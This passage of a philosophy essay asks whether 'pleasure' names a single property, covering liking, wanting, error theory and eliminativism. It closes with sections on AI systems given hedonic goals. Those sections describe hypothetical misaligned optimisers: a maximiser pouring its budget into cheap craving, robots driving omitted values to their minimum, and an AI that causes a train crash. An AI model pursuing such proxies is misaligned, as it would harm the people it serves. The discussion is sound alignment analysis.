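She could also combine the two methods, for instance by setting value at *L* + 0.1·*L*·*W*. Wanting then adds to an experience's value only if there is some liking. This gives X 9.6, Y 5.7 and the addict 0. It fits ordinary judgements better than plain adding or multiplying, but only because somebody designed it to fit them. The 0.1 is another weight with no obvious source, and it too depends on the unit for wanting.

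Kahneman and colleagues face a similar interaction between the parts of a day. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes the better afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They solve this by requiring each moment's rating to include all such effects, so that the ratings can be added. A hedonist could likewise require the score for wanting to include the effect of liking. But that score would no longer measure wanting as neuroscientists do when they test how hard a rat works for food.

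### Weights as credences

There is another way to understand the weights. A hedonist might believe that pleasure is only one of the components and be unsure which. If she is 60% confident that it is liking, 20% confident that it is wanting and 20% confident that it is evaluation, she can calculate the expected amount of pleasure in X:

0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2.

The sum is the same as before, but the numbers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are now credences, meaning degrees of belief. If they were amounts, X would contain 6.2 units of pleasure. On this interpretation, X contains 8, 2 or 5 units, and she doesn't know which. The 6.2 is the expected value.

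Credences should change with evidence. Suppose she could find out which component is pleasure before choosing between X and Y. If it was liking, she would choose X and get 8. If it was wanting, she would choose Y and get 9, and if it was evaluation, she would choose Y and get 6. Before finding out, she can expect to get

0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.8,

which is 1.6 more than she can expect by choosing X straight away. So she has a reason to wait for more research, or at least to avoid decisions that she can't undo. Someone who thinks that pleasure really is 60% liking has no such reason, because she isn't missing any information.

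Credences also have to add up to 1 if one of the components must be pleasure, and they can't be negative, so a negative weight expressing the idea that craving is bad can't be a credence. Credences make sense only if there is something to be right or wrong about. If "pleasure" partially refers to both liking and felt pleasantness, and there is no fact about which one it names, a hedonist can't be 60% confident that it names liking. She can still be 60% confident that liking is what makes experiences good, because that claim is about value, not about a word.

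Credences don't solve the problem of units. To calculate the 6.2, we had to assume that one unit of liking, if liking is pleasure, is worth as much as one unit of wanting, if wanting is pleasure. Tripling the wanting scores gives expected values of 7.0 for X and 8.4 for Y, as it did before. The change of scale alone would then lead the hedonist to choose Y, because of a possibility that she thinks is only 20% likely.

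She could avoid this by acting on whichever view she finds most likely. She would then choose X because it has more liking, and no change to the other scales would affect her choice. But she would still choose X even if Y had almost as much liking and was far better in every other respect. Most people would want to take some account of the 40% chance that liking isn't what matters, and doing that in a principled way requires comparing units, which she was trying to avoid.

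### Ranking only where the weights agree

A more cautious hedonist can decide which sets of weights are reasonable, and call one experience better than another only if it is better under all of them.

Suppose a third evening, Z, scores 9 for liking, 3 for wanting and 6 for evaluation. Z scores one point higher than X on each component, so its weighted total is higher by *wL* + *wW* + *wE*, which is more than 0 if all the weights are positive. Tripling the wanting scores or moving a scale's zero doesn't change the ranking, because Z still scores higher on every component. To rank these two evenings, we need to know only which has more of each component, not how much more.

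This principle is hard to reject. People violated a similar one in the cold-water experiment, where the longer trial included everything bad in the shorter one and more. They did so when choosing from memory but followed the principle when they saw descriptions side by side, which is some evidence that they would accept it on reflection.

This ranking depends on the weights being positive. If wanting is bad in itself, with a weight of −2, and liking and evaluation have weights of 1 and 0.5, Z is worse than X by 0.5. A hedonist who isn't sure whether wanting is good or bad would therefore have to leave even this easy comparison undecided, or compare the two evenings on liking and evaluation alone.

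She can't say which of X and Y is better without narrowing the range of weights. X is better if and only if

5·*wL* > 7·*wW* + *wE*,

because X is 5 points ahead on liking, 7 behind on wanting and 1 behind on evaluation. If the weights add up to 1 and liking gets at least 0.6, X wins however she divides the rest. So people who disagree about the exact weights could still agree that the record is better. But the 0.6 is a weight for these particular units, so they would have to agree on the units first.

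In ordinary pleasures, liking, wanting and evaluation tend to rise and fall together, so the cautious rule can often rank one pleasure above another. For example, it will usually rank cold water on a hot day above a lukewarm cup of tea. But it gives no ranking in many of the cases where one experience is higher on one component and lower on another, and those are the cases that made weights necessary.

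The rule can fail to rank even X and Z when they differ in duration. If we multiply each score by the number of minutes, an hour of X gives totals of 480 for liking, 120 for wanting and 300 for evaluation, and fifty minutes of Z give 450, 150 and 300. Z is better minute for minute, but X has more total liking and Z has more total wanting. The cautious hedonist mostly can't say when a pleasure's greater length makes up for its lower intensity, which Sidgwick's hedonist needed to be able to do.

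She also can't treat undecided cases as ties. If X and Y were exactly equal, a slight improvement to X would make it better than Y. But an evening that scored 8.1, 2.1 and 5.1 would be better than X and still neither better nor worse than Y. And if she thinks she may choose either option whenever the rule doesn't rank them, she can end up with a worse one through swaps that each seem reasonable. Starting with Z, she may swap it for Y, because Z has more liking and Y has more wanting. She may then swap Y for X, because the rule doesn't rank those either. But X is worse than Z on every set of positive weights.

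## Concluding that nothing is pleasure

A hedonist who can't defend one component, a list of components or a set of weights might conclude that there is no such thing as pleasure. Chemists eventually drew that conclusion about phlogiston. An error theorist about "pleasure" argues like this:

1. "Pleasure" purports to name one property that makes experiences good.
2. There is no such property. There are only liking, wanting, evaluation and felt pleasantness, which can occur apart, and none of them does the whole job.
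3. So "pleasure" names nothing, and claims about the value of pleasure are untrue.

The argument about "suffering" has the same form.

The error theorist has to be careful about "names nothing". The word "unicorn" seems to name a property, though no animal has it. If "pleasure" were like that, "all pleasures are good" would be true by the usual rules of logic, since nobody could find a pleasure that wasn't good. Hedonism says that, for every *x*,

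*x* is a pleasure if and only if *x* is good,

and if there are no pleasures, this is true exactly when nothing is good. So someone who thought that nothing was pleasure and nothing was good would have to call hedonism true. An error theorist does better to say that "pleasure" fails to name any property at all, which leaves a hole in the sentence, as if a hedonist had said that all and only blorps are good.

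### Mackie and Joyce on morality

The best-known error theories are about morality. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who call stealing wrong mean that it has a property that gives everyone a reason not to steal, whatever they want. He thought nothing has a property that strange, so all such claims are false. According to Katz's *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, the more recent philosopher Richard Joyce also believes that morality is mistaken throughout, because it makes claims on people that don't come wholly from their own desires or institutional commitments. A chess player has a reason not to move her rook diagonally because she has agreed to play chess, but moral rules are supposed to bind even people who never agreed to them.

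The argument about pleasure resembles these in form. Someone says what a word has to name, fails to find it and concludes that claims using the word are untrue. But Mackie found nothing that came close, whereas people looking for pleasure found several things that do. A detective should conclude that there was no thief if he learns that the owner mislaid her necklace, but not if he expected one thief and learns that there were two.

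An error theorist could argue that nothing is pleasure because none of the components makes experiences good, rather than because they aren't a single property. Her argument would then be closer to Mackie's and Joyce's, but the evidence from rats, addicts and brain scans that the components can separate would be irrelevant to it. Joyce would deny that pleasure gives people reasons of this kind even if liking, wanting and feeling were inseparable. The separation of the components therefore shows that nothing is pleasure only if the word "pleasure" must refer to a single property.

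### Is unity part of the meaning?

"Atom" comes from a Greek word for something uncuttable, and many nineteenth-century chemists thought that atoms had no parts. After J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897, physicists learned that atoms do have parts. They didn't conclude that atoms don't exist, because the things that combined in fixed proportions to make water were still there. People had just been wrong to think those things were indivisible. Lewis's rule allows for this, since it lets a word refer to something that only nearly fits what people believe about it.

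There is some evidence that unity is a belief of the same sort. Parfit found no quality common to the pleasures on his list, but still called them pleasures. Labukt was prepared to accept that there are several hedonic tones, and didn't suggest that hot baths would then stop being pleasant. But these philosophers were thinking about variety splitting, so their examples show only that people can give up the idea that all pleasures feel alike.

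English speakers already distinguish wanting from enjoying. People say "I don't even enjoy these any more" as they light another cigarette, and their friends understand them. Learning that the two have different mechanisms in the brain would hardly persuade them that they had never enjoyed anything. Liking that isn't felt would surprise them more. Most would probably say that it wasn't pleasure, or that pleasure was odder than they had thought, and in either case they would still be assuming that pleasures exist.

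The error theorist has a better case against "pleasure" as hedonists use it. Suppose a hedonist defines pleasure as the one property that makes every good experience good and that varies along a single scale. If nothing meets this definition, her word refers to nothing, even though her neighbours' word "pleasure" refers to something. Lewis (1970) held roughly this view of words that scientists introduce through a theory. But the hedonist can loosen her definition, and she probably should, since she wanted a theory about the experiences that she and her neighbours both value.

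The comparison with atoms is of limited use to a hedonist. Electrons are parts of atoms, but a free electron isn't an atom. We could likewise say that craving is part of many pleasures, but that an addict's craving on its own isn't a pleasure. That would let us keep treating pleasures as wholes, but it wouldn't tell us why they are worth having. Someone who cared about atoms only for their weight would learn from physics that nearly all of it is in the nucleus. A hedonist cares about pleasures only for their goodness, so she still has to ask what about them is good.

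### Pain as a precedent

Philosophers have already had this argument about pain. Scientists once thought that special receptors in the body sent pain signals to a pain centre in the brain, but they found neither. In the 1960s Ronald Melzack and his colleagues proposed that ordinary pain has three aspects. According to *Eliminativism Redux* (Gligorov, 2025), on their account the pain of a stubbed toe includes a sensation with a location, an intensity and a quality such as sharpness. It is also unpleasant and makes you pull your foot away, and attention, expectation and learning affect it. Melzack and Kenneth Casey assigned each aspect its own pathways or regions in the nervous system, so their account is an example of component splitting.

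Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, imagined answering a sceptic by designing a robot that felt pain. He argued that the ordinary concept of pain doesn't give the designer a consistent specification. People believe that nobody can be wrong about being in pain, and that pain is awful by its nature. But some patients on morphine report pain that no longer seems bad to them. If they can't be wrong about being in pain, then some pains aren't awful, which contradicts the second belief. So no state of a robot or a person could have all the features that people take to be essential to pain.

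A man with a broken leg and no drugs is in awful pain and knows it, so one might object that this is a problem only for people on morphine. Dennett's defenders can reply that if morphine can remove the awfulness and leave the pain, awfulness was never essential to pain, even to his. That seems right, but it gives us a reason to drop only one belief about pain. To conclude that nobody is ever in pain, we would have to insist that both beliefs are essential, so that a state lacking either feature isn't pain. The man has no reason to insist on that, and his leg will hurt just as much whichever belief he drops.

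People also manage with other tensions in the concept of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conflicting threads in common sense, one treating a pain as a thing and the other as an experience. We say that a pain is in a foot, but also that there is no pain unless somebody feels it. If the foot is in a shoe, nobody infers that the pain is in the shoe.

Corns (2017), in *Why pain is not a natural kind*, accepts that pain is real and a ubiquitous part of everyday life, but objects to the place of "pain" in science. She argues that genetic, chemical, biological, psychological and social mechanisms converge to produce each pain, that they converge differently from case to case, and that none of them is a mechanism *for* pain. Scientists who look for laws about pain therefore do worse than they would with other categories. For example, the philosopher Matthew Fulkerson generalises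 that music and pleasant smells can relieve pain. Corns answers that they relieve bad feelings in general, so a generalisation about bad feelings predicts and explains more. She thinks that other categories keep doing better than "pain" in this way, and that scientists should stop using "pain" in their generalisations, a position philosophers call scientific eliminativism.

It doesn't follow that there are no pains. Every pain can have mechanisms without all pains sharing one, just as everyone can have a mother without anyone being the mother of everyone. A kind is natural in Corns's sense only if scientists can explain and predict better by using it than by using anything else, and a thing can exist without belonging to such a kind. Gligorov reports Corns's comparison with Sunday mornings, which have no science of their own, though people rely on them when they arrange to meet for brunch.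 If you find a stranger writhing on the ground, "she's in pain" is the best explanation you will get, and it's enough for you to know what to do next.

A similar case against "pleasure" in science looks fairly strong. Someone predicting a rat's behaviour from how much pleasure sugar gave it would wrongly expect the dopamine-depleted rats to eat. Berridge and Robinson could predict better by distinguishing liking from wanting. But if Corns's reasoning is sound, this is a reason for neuroscientists to avoid the word, and it doesn't show that the walker's drink of water wasn't a pleasure.

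Gligorov doubts that scientists could drop the word "pain" while everyone else keeps it. She argues that everyday talk about pain is a theory that evidence can test. It contains generalisations about causes (hot surfaces, stubbed toes), effects (crying out, pulling away) and remedies (rubbing the sore place, taking a pill). The everyday word can be holding science back only if scientists and everyone else mean the same thing by it, and in that case, she says, dropping it from science leads to dropping it everywhere. Valerie Hardcastle accepted that result. She wanted to replace "pain", in conversation as well as in the laboratory, with separate words for a system that processes painful stimuli and a system that inhibits the processing. Gligorov instead concludes that nobody needs to drop the word, because neuroscience already shapes what ordinary people mean by it.

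She is right that everyday claims about pain are testable, but most of them pass: touching a hot stove does hurt. A generalisation can be true, and the best one available to somebody in a kitchen, even if a physiologist has a better one. Similarly, "the sun rises at six tomorrow" is as testable as anything in astronomy, and a farmer would be foolish to give up the word "sunrise" even though astronomers can describe the sky without it.

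### Where to drop a word and where to keep it

Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects to calling positions like Hardcastle's eliminativism. Traditional eliminativists denied that things such as beliefs exist, whereas someone who divides pain into several kinds still accepts that everything in the original category exists. The same point applies to the error theorist's second step. If a supposed single property turns out to be liking, wanting, evaluation and feeling, she has shown that the category should be divided, but she needs a further argument to show that it was empty.

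Taylor and Vickers avoid that issue by asking when people would understand each other better without a word. They call their position selective eliminativism because the answer depends on the discussion. They give two signs that people should drop a fragmented term from a discussion. One is that the term is used for many different theoretical purposes, so people are likely to mean slightly different things by it. The other is that conclusions depend heavily on exactly what it means. For example, a materials scientist who needs to distinguish resistance to scratching from resistance to denting should use those words instead of "hard", but "hard" is still fine for describing a bed.

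They don't think that defining one's terms is enough. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, and he explicitly defined what he meant by "theory". Other philosophers meant something slightly different, on which the theory was consistent, and a largely verbal dispute followed. A hedonist who defines "pleasure" as liking can expect a similar dispute. Her readers will keep testing her claims against their own idea of pleasure, and she may start relying on that idea again herself.

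People can also disagree about whether a concept has fragmented. *Are concepts a natural kind?* (Löhr, 2023) discusses Machery's proposal that psychologists stop using the word "concept" because it covers three kinds of stored information: typical features, remembered examples, and beliefs about causes. For "dog", these might be barking, the neighbour's terrier, and a belief about what makes puppies grow into dogs. Psychologists have argued about which of the three concepts really are, and Machery thinks the argument is pointless. Löhr agrees but keeps the word. He thinks Machery was wrong to sort the information by its content, because what matters is how the pieces connect and work together in memory. A defender of pleasure could similarly argue that liking, wanting and evaluation are different processes but might form one kind if they normally work together to get an animal what it needs.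 That would help a psychologist more than a hedonist, who has to say what is good when the system breaks down.

Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, defend keeping some fragmented concepts, including the concept of a natural kind, which Hacking wanted philosophers to abandon. They grant that no single theory fits everything people have called a natural kind, but argue that a concept can be useful for starting an investigation even if it is useless for stating the results. Geneticists, for example, began studying genes without a complete theory of development. They identified a gene by the visible effects of its mutations, interfered with it and watched what changed, and so discovered that "gene" covers several things. Conix and Chi judge a concept by weighing this usefulness against the confusion it causes, whether or not everything under it is alike.

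The word "pleasure" has been useful for asking questions. People came to doubt that the brain's "pleasure centre" had been discovered only by asking whether patients who pressed a button to stimulate it were enjoying themselves. The word is also useful in ethics, where "Which part of pleasure makes it good?" is a sensible question that would be hard to ask without a word for the whole bundle of properties.

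Whether to use the word "pleasure" in ethics therefore depends on the purpose. The sentence "all and only pleasures are good" shows both of Taylor and Vickers's warning signs. Hedonists have used "pleasure" for what people enjoy, for what makes experiences good, for a quantity they can add up, and in Bentham's case for what moves people to act, and their theory depends on what the word covers. A hedonist should therefore state her theory without it, by naming the component or components she means. She can still use it to ask the question, or to tell a friend that a visit would give his grandmother pleasure, because in her case the components will almost certainly occur together. A court deciding whether a farmer let a lame cow suffer likewise rarely needs to know whether dislike and felt unpleasantness can occur separately, though it might if the animal were a crab.

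### Discrediting the value instead

Science could threaten hedonism even if pleasure exists, by showing that people are wrong to think it good. Katz discusses this threat in a reply to Joyce. Like Street, Joyce explains beliefs about value by natural selection and infers that these beliefs are no evidence of anything's value.

Katz thinks neuroscience could make things worse or better for hedonists. It would be worse if pleasure's apparent value were a projection of our desires, so that things seemed good only because we already wanted them, and he allows that some positive feelings may be like that. It would also be worse if judgements about pleasure came from a recent adaptation for telling each other stories that help people cooperate. It would be better if those judgements responded to something old and biologically deep. He finds this plausible because young mammals, and perhaps young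 birds, depend on parents who can read their distress and contentment. He adds that even if our minds construct the value of pleasure, many other vertebrates share in constructing it.

Katz also responds to the debunkers' claim that a world with brains and beliefs but no value is simpler than one that also has value. He argues that the brain state, the experience and its value may be one thing under three descriptions. If so, leaving value out doesn't make the world simpler.

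These arguments alone give hedonism little support. Even if pleasure reliably tracks how well an animal's body is doing, a sign of something good needn't be good itself. The simplicity argument shows only that value *could* be identical to some brain state, and a hedonist would still need to know which one. If liking and felt pleasantness involve different brain states, they can't both be identical to goodness.

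Splitting valence into components does help her answer the charge of projection. If things seemed good only because people wanted them, then whatever someone strongly wanted should seem good to him. But the addict, and Carruthers playing solitaire, want things that barely seem good to them, if at all. Katz uses Berridge's work in a related way. He thinks that a craving can be fulfilled without any felt satisfaction, and that whatever pleasure turns out to be in the brain, it still seems plausible that what matters about it is how it feels. But a debunker can say instead that the appearance of goodness is a projection of liking, and the addicts are no evidence against that.

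Hedonists can also object to basing all reasons on desires, as Katz says Joyce does outside institutions. Someone could be so depressed that he has no desire that treatment would serve, even though the treatment would certainly work. On Joyce's view he has no reason to accept it, which Katz thinks is a serious drawback to accept for a simpler picture of the world. Joyce can accept this conclusion and add that the man's friends may still have reasons of their own to get him treated. But many people will be more confident that the depressed man has a reason to get better than in any theory about where reasons come from.

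### What a hedonist could do next

A hedonist who accepts the error theorist's argument can still introduce a new term. She can make the definite claim that all and only felt pleasantness is good, and all and only felt unpleasantness is bad, without using the discredited word. Katz expects something like this, since he thinks that the everyday concept of pleasure may prove too crude for neuroscience and ethics, and that more refined concepts could replace it. This makes the error theory much less alarming than Mackie's error theory about morality. The hedonist would only have picked the wrong word, whereas Mackie couldn't have rescued morality by finding another word for wrongness, because he thought that nothing had the authority wrongness was supposed to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, has likewise argued against dropping a value just because one has redescribed the thing one valued.

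Or she could keep "pleasure" as a useful fiction. Joyce has suggested that people who no longer believe in morality might go on thinking in moral terms because doing so helps them resist temptation. Physicists similarly treat gases as if their molecules took up no space, and get good answers until the pressure is high. Treating pleasure as one thing works for peaches and hot baths, but it fails for the addict, the drinker and the rat, where someone who wanted guidance would need to know about the separate components. A hedonist would also have trouble explaining what the fiction is useful for, because she believed that pleasure was the only thing ultimately worth getting. If nothing is pleasure, she needs another account of what is worth getting before she can say that the fiction helps anyone get it.

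Or she could adopt another theory of value, such as that people's lives go well when they get what they want, or that knowledge and friendship are valuable in their own right. The argument that nothing is pleasure removes one candidate for the good but doesn't support either of these. "Wanting" has the same problem as "pleasure", since longing for something and being driven towards it can occur separately. Or she might conclude that nothing is good or bad. But she came to doubt "pleasure" by learning more about what happens when someone drinks cold water or breaks a leg, and nothing she learned suggests that breaking a leg doesn't matter.

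The error theory also does badly on the four test cases. If "pleasure" names nothing, the addict has no pleasure, which is the answer nearly everyone wants, but the rat that licks its lips, the drinker, and the woman enjoying her parachute jump have none either. If "suffering" also names nothing, the man who thinks his parachute has failed isn't suffering. An error theorist who wants to say that the woman is having a better time than the man will have to describe the difference between them, and that description would give hedonists most of what they needed the two words for.

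## An AI whose goal is stated in hedonic terms

Programmers might one day give an AI system the goal of increasing pleasure and reducing suffering. *Qualia Optimization* (Thomas, 2025) already proposes objectives that include the pleasure and pain an AI system might itself have, alongside how well it does its task. A person who learns that liking and wanting can occur apart can keep giving her friends cold drinks while she thinks about what this means. But a system that chooses by calculating a score needs a number for every outcome it considers, including outcomes where people want things they don't like.

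### Translating the old goal

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If programmers state the agent's goal in those terms and the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may stop making sense. This is usually called an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

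The programmers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about what the agent does to the world. The inputs are only a sign of that, and the agent may try to manipulate them. For example, an AI whose goal is to hear people say they feel wonderful could pay them to say it.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. Let *U*₀(*o*) be the value that the goal gave to each state *o* of the old model. The agent looks for a mapping φ that assigns each state *s* of the new model to one or more old states, with a probability for each. It also looks for a second mapping that runs from old states to new ones. It chooses the two mappings so that each model predicts like the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and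 translates the answer back, it should get almost what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. The new value of *s* is then the average of the old values, weighted by the probabilities:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · *U*₀(*o*).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best mapping his program found in ten runs maps each end to the corresponding end, and the second and fourth places to the old second and third. It maps the new middle place to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right end keeps its value of 1 and everywhere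 else gets 0, as most people would expect.

The split doesn't matter here because the old second and third places were both worth 0. If the goal had been to stand in the old third place, the middle of the longer corridor would have been worth 0.496.

Something similar would happen with pleasure. Suppose an AI's old model has only two states a person can be in, pleasure (worth 1) and no pleasure (worth 0), and its new model distinguishes liking from wanting. If "wanted but not liked" maps to "pleasure" with probability 0.5, the AI would value craving without enjoyment at 0.5. That value depends only on how well one model imitates the other, not on whether craving is worth anything, even though it looks like a fair compromise.

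The number therefore depends on what the AI can observe. Suppose an AI sees only whether people come back for more. In its old model, people who had pleasure came back 90% of the time and everyone else 10%. Addicts who no longer enjoy their drug also come back 90% of the time. If we judge a mapping only by how well it predicts observations, the best one treats these addicts as having pleasure with probability 1, so their craving gets full value. A second AI has the same goal but also has a camera that detects smiles. People who have pleasure smile 90% of the time, and everyone else, including the addicts, 10%. The addicts now come back as often as people who have pleasure but smile as rarely as people who don't. If smiling and coming back are otherwise unrelated, the best mapping gives the addicts a probability of exactly 0.5, so adding the camera halves the value of their craving.

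The 0.5 is the probability of a state in a model that the AI has already rejected, not a credence that craving is pleasure, so no argument about the value of craving would change it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and says that it takes too much computing for large models and that he hasn't worked out what to do if the agent's sensors change.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one agent's model is certain to translate into another's. It considers two agents whose models make the same predictions but explain them by different hidden variables, and it divides what the agents observe into parts. Each agent's hidden variable has to account for every connection between the parts. Under these assumptions, an agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other agent's if and only if its own variable can be worked out from any single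 part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Every region has the same temperature, so measuring one region is enough, and once you know the temperature, the details of one region give no further information about the details of another.

Pleasure roughly meets this condition in ordinary cases, because you can tell that someone enjoyed a peach either from her face or from her buying another. It fails the condition for an addict, whose behaviour suggests pleasure but whose face doesn't. The theorem also assumes that the two models make the same predictions, whereas scientists separated liking from wanting partly by finding rats for which the old model's predictions were wrong. So the theorem never guaranteed that an AI could translate "pleasure" into a better model.

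Some current AI systems already restate their goals when their picture of the world changes. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. The agent keeps a plain-English description of its goal and, at each new level, turns it into a list of yes-or-no requirements about the objects there. This works because the game provides rewards, and the agent can revise its goal after seeing one. An AI that decided "pleasure" meant craving would get no such correction, because the only thing that happens when someone produces real pleasure is that a person feels it.

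### Rescuing the goal

Yudkowsky thinks an agent should usually keep its values when it learns what the things it values are made of. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives his argument, using an imaginary people who value warmth for its own sake, not just for how it feels, and whose scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warm water still contains heat, because heat is that motion, and that they should value the motion as they valued warmth. Or they could despair because the universe contains only particles and no real warmth. Yudkowsky recommends the first response as a default. It applies easily to someone who worries that happiness is "just neurons firing".

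He thinks the case would be harder if people had treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one valuable warmth. After discovering that the two differ, they would by default say that there are two kinds of valuable warm thing. But they might also find some reason to feel differently about chilis or fires, and then it would be less obvious which kind of heat should keep its value.

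Even that case is easier than pleasure, because a chili and a fireplace are separate objects, and people can ask themselves how much they care about each. Splitting pleasure into components is more like learning that the glow people loved in a fire was both heat and light. Remembering how much they loved fires wouldn't tell them how much to value a dark stove or a cold lamp. An AI that followed the default would value both heat and light. For pleasure, this would mean valuing wanting as well as liking, so the addict's craving would count as good again.

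The default does rule out deciding that nothing has value. Yudkowsky compares three agents: someone confused about warmth, an agent that has erased all concern for it, and an agent that values the motion of particles. The last two are consistent and neither would want to become the other, so the confused person can't use consistency to choose between them. He appeals instead to the confused person's own sense that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere isn't sensible. He admits this won't persuade anyone who has already stopped caring, but programmers choosing an AI's goal still care.

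An AI that accepted the error theory about pleasure and suffering, and had no other goal, would be like the agent that erased its concern for warmth. It would score every plan 0, so it would have no reason to prefer curing a toothache to causing one. People are safer than AI systems here, because someone who has talked himself out of a value still has the feelings that could lead him back to it, while a system that had deleted the value would have nothing to restore it. Yudkowsky remarks that, for this reason, it is perhaps lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code.

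He also describes a way to correct mistakes. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had built a moral theory on the value of caloric could look for the most similar thing that exists, which might be electricity, but it would be wiser to go back to the feeling of warmth that came before the theory. If pleasure turns out not to be one measurable property, hedonists could likewise go back to their convictions about cold water and toothache. De Blanc's method can't do this, because it looks for whatever fits the old model best. An AI given only the theory couldn't do it either, since it would have no earlier convictions to go back to, so its programmers would have to give it the clear cases too.

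An AI that discarded every theory with a mistake in its history might also discard principles worth keeping. As Arbital points out, people may have arrived at some of the principles they value most, such as the rights of all thinking beings, through factual mistakes about God and souls.

### What a maximiser does with a weighted sum

The weighted formula causes another problem when an AI tries to maximize the total. Suppose it has a budget of 100. A unit of liking costs 2, a unit of wanting costs 1 and a unit of evaluation costs 4, and their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each unit of budget then buys 0.3 of value if spent on liking, 0.2 if spent on wanting and 0.05 if spent on evaluation. So the AI spends everything on liking and produces 50 units, for a score of 30. It produces no wanting or evaluation, although the formula gives both a positive weight.

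If the cost of wanting halves, each unit of budget spent on it adds 0.4 to the score, so the AI spends its whole budget on wanting. It produces 200 units of wanting, scores 40, and reports an improvement of a third, even though nobody likes anything.

A smaller weight on wanting wouldn't protect people for long. If each unit of wanting took 0.01 units of resources to produce, the AI would choose it at any weight above 0.003. Berridge and Robinson's finding that the brain's wanting systems are large and robust, while its liking systems are small and fragile, suggests that wanting may well take fewer resources to produce. The result depends on the resources needed per unit staying the same however much the AI produces. If each further unit of wanting were harder to produce than the last, the AI would eventually use some of its resources for something else.

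If the AI instead maximizes the product of the three scores, it spends a third of the budget on each component, whatever the prices. At the original prices, it gets 16.7 units of liking, 33.3 of wanting and 8.3 of evaluation. If wanting becomes cheaper, the AI gets more of it for the same money but moves nothing away from liking. That is an advantage, but if only liking matters, the AI wastes two thirds of the budget.

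The formula also leaves out felt pleasantness, and a maximiser treats anything its goal omits as a source of spare resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved this for a model in which a person cares about several features of the world and a robot's goal includes only some of them. If the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every feature its goal omits is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could take resources from that feature to improve one its goal includes. In one example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but the system pursues only the first two. The designer gains at first but later loses more than they gained.

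Adding felt pleasantness to the list wouldn't be enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a goal can respond to every feature people care about and still be catastrophic, meaning that a strong enough maximiser would drive the value of the world towards its minimum. In their example with two trains and two switches, the people in charge value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An AI that agrees with them about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash.

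This result shows that such a goal is possible, but not how often training would produce it. Pleasure is a bad case, though, because its components occur together in nearly all ordinary pleasures. An AI could match people's judgements about peaches, hot baths and music and still overrate craving without enjoyment, and tests on ordinary pleasures wouldn't reveal the error.

Cross and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how hard an AI optimises. One design, the quantilizer, picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of those available. Suppose the AI in the budget example with cheap wanting chose at random among the best-scoring tenth of all ways to divide the money. On average it would spend about three quarters on wanting and a fifth on liking. People would still crave more than they should, but some would also enjoy something.

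### Which AI states would count?

An AI that had to increase pleasure wherever it occurs would also have to decide whether AI systems have any. The philosopher Patrick Butlin discusses what this would take in the slides for his 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. He sets aside the dispute over whether valence describes or commands and focuses on what a valenced experience does. On his account, the experience has to be conscious and has to pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a state or a stimulus. It also has to motivate an action that implies a favourable or unfavourable attitude to that thing, perhaps by changing what the system has learned. For example, touching a bruise feels bad and makes you stop, whereas turning left at a junction out of habit implies no attitude to the junction. Butlin suggests, more tentatively, that a valenced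 experience feeds into further thinking rather than causing an action directly.

Some numbers that programmers call "reward" or "value" fail these conditions. When programmers train a simple network by reward, the network processes its input and produces an output before they adjust its connections according to the reward. The reward makes no difference to how the network processed that input, so Butlin concludes that the network doesn't experience the input as good or bad. Some models receive their past rewards as part of their input and can relate them to earlier inputs and actions, which affects what they do next, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

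A deep Q-network, a type of program that learned to play video games, scores each available action and usually takes the one with the highest score. Butlin thinks these scores are "more like feelings of motivation", because they result from evaluating the actions and don't feed into any further thinking. He is more favourable to part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. It evaluates positions that might arise later in the game, and these evaluations change which moves the program is likely to make. This happens during play, without any reward or learning.

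The verdict on deep Q-networks matters because the values they output are so easy to inflate. Adding a million to all of them wouldn't change a network's choices. An AI that counted these values as pleasure could run a tiny program with enormous values and, by its own count, produce more pleasure in an afternoon than all the animals on earth have ever had. Counting wanting as pleasure was already a mistake in the addict's case, but here it would lead the AI to spend all its resources on such programs.

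One objection is that no machine could have valenced experiences, because only living things that maintain themselves have the interests that make things good or bad for them. Butlin replies that animals have valenced experiences about events outside their bodies, such as reproduction, and that a machine could copy the internal processes involved. If conscious experience depends only on what happens inside a system, the machine could have these experiences too. Someone who thinks the system's material also matters will reject this last step.

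The evidence about language models is also unclear. Williams discusses a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found patterns of activity in a model that correspond to emotions such as fear and sadness. The model uses the same patterns for its own apparent emotions, the user's, and those of characters in a story. An AI that counted every appearance of the sadness pattern as suffering would therefore count a model as suffering whenever the model read about a sad character.

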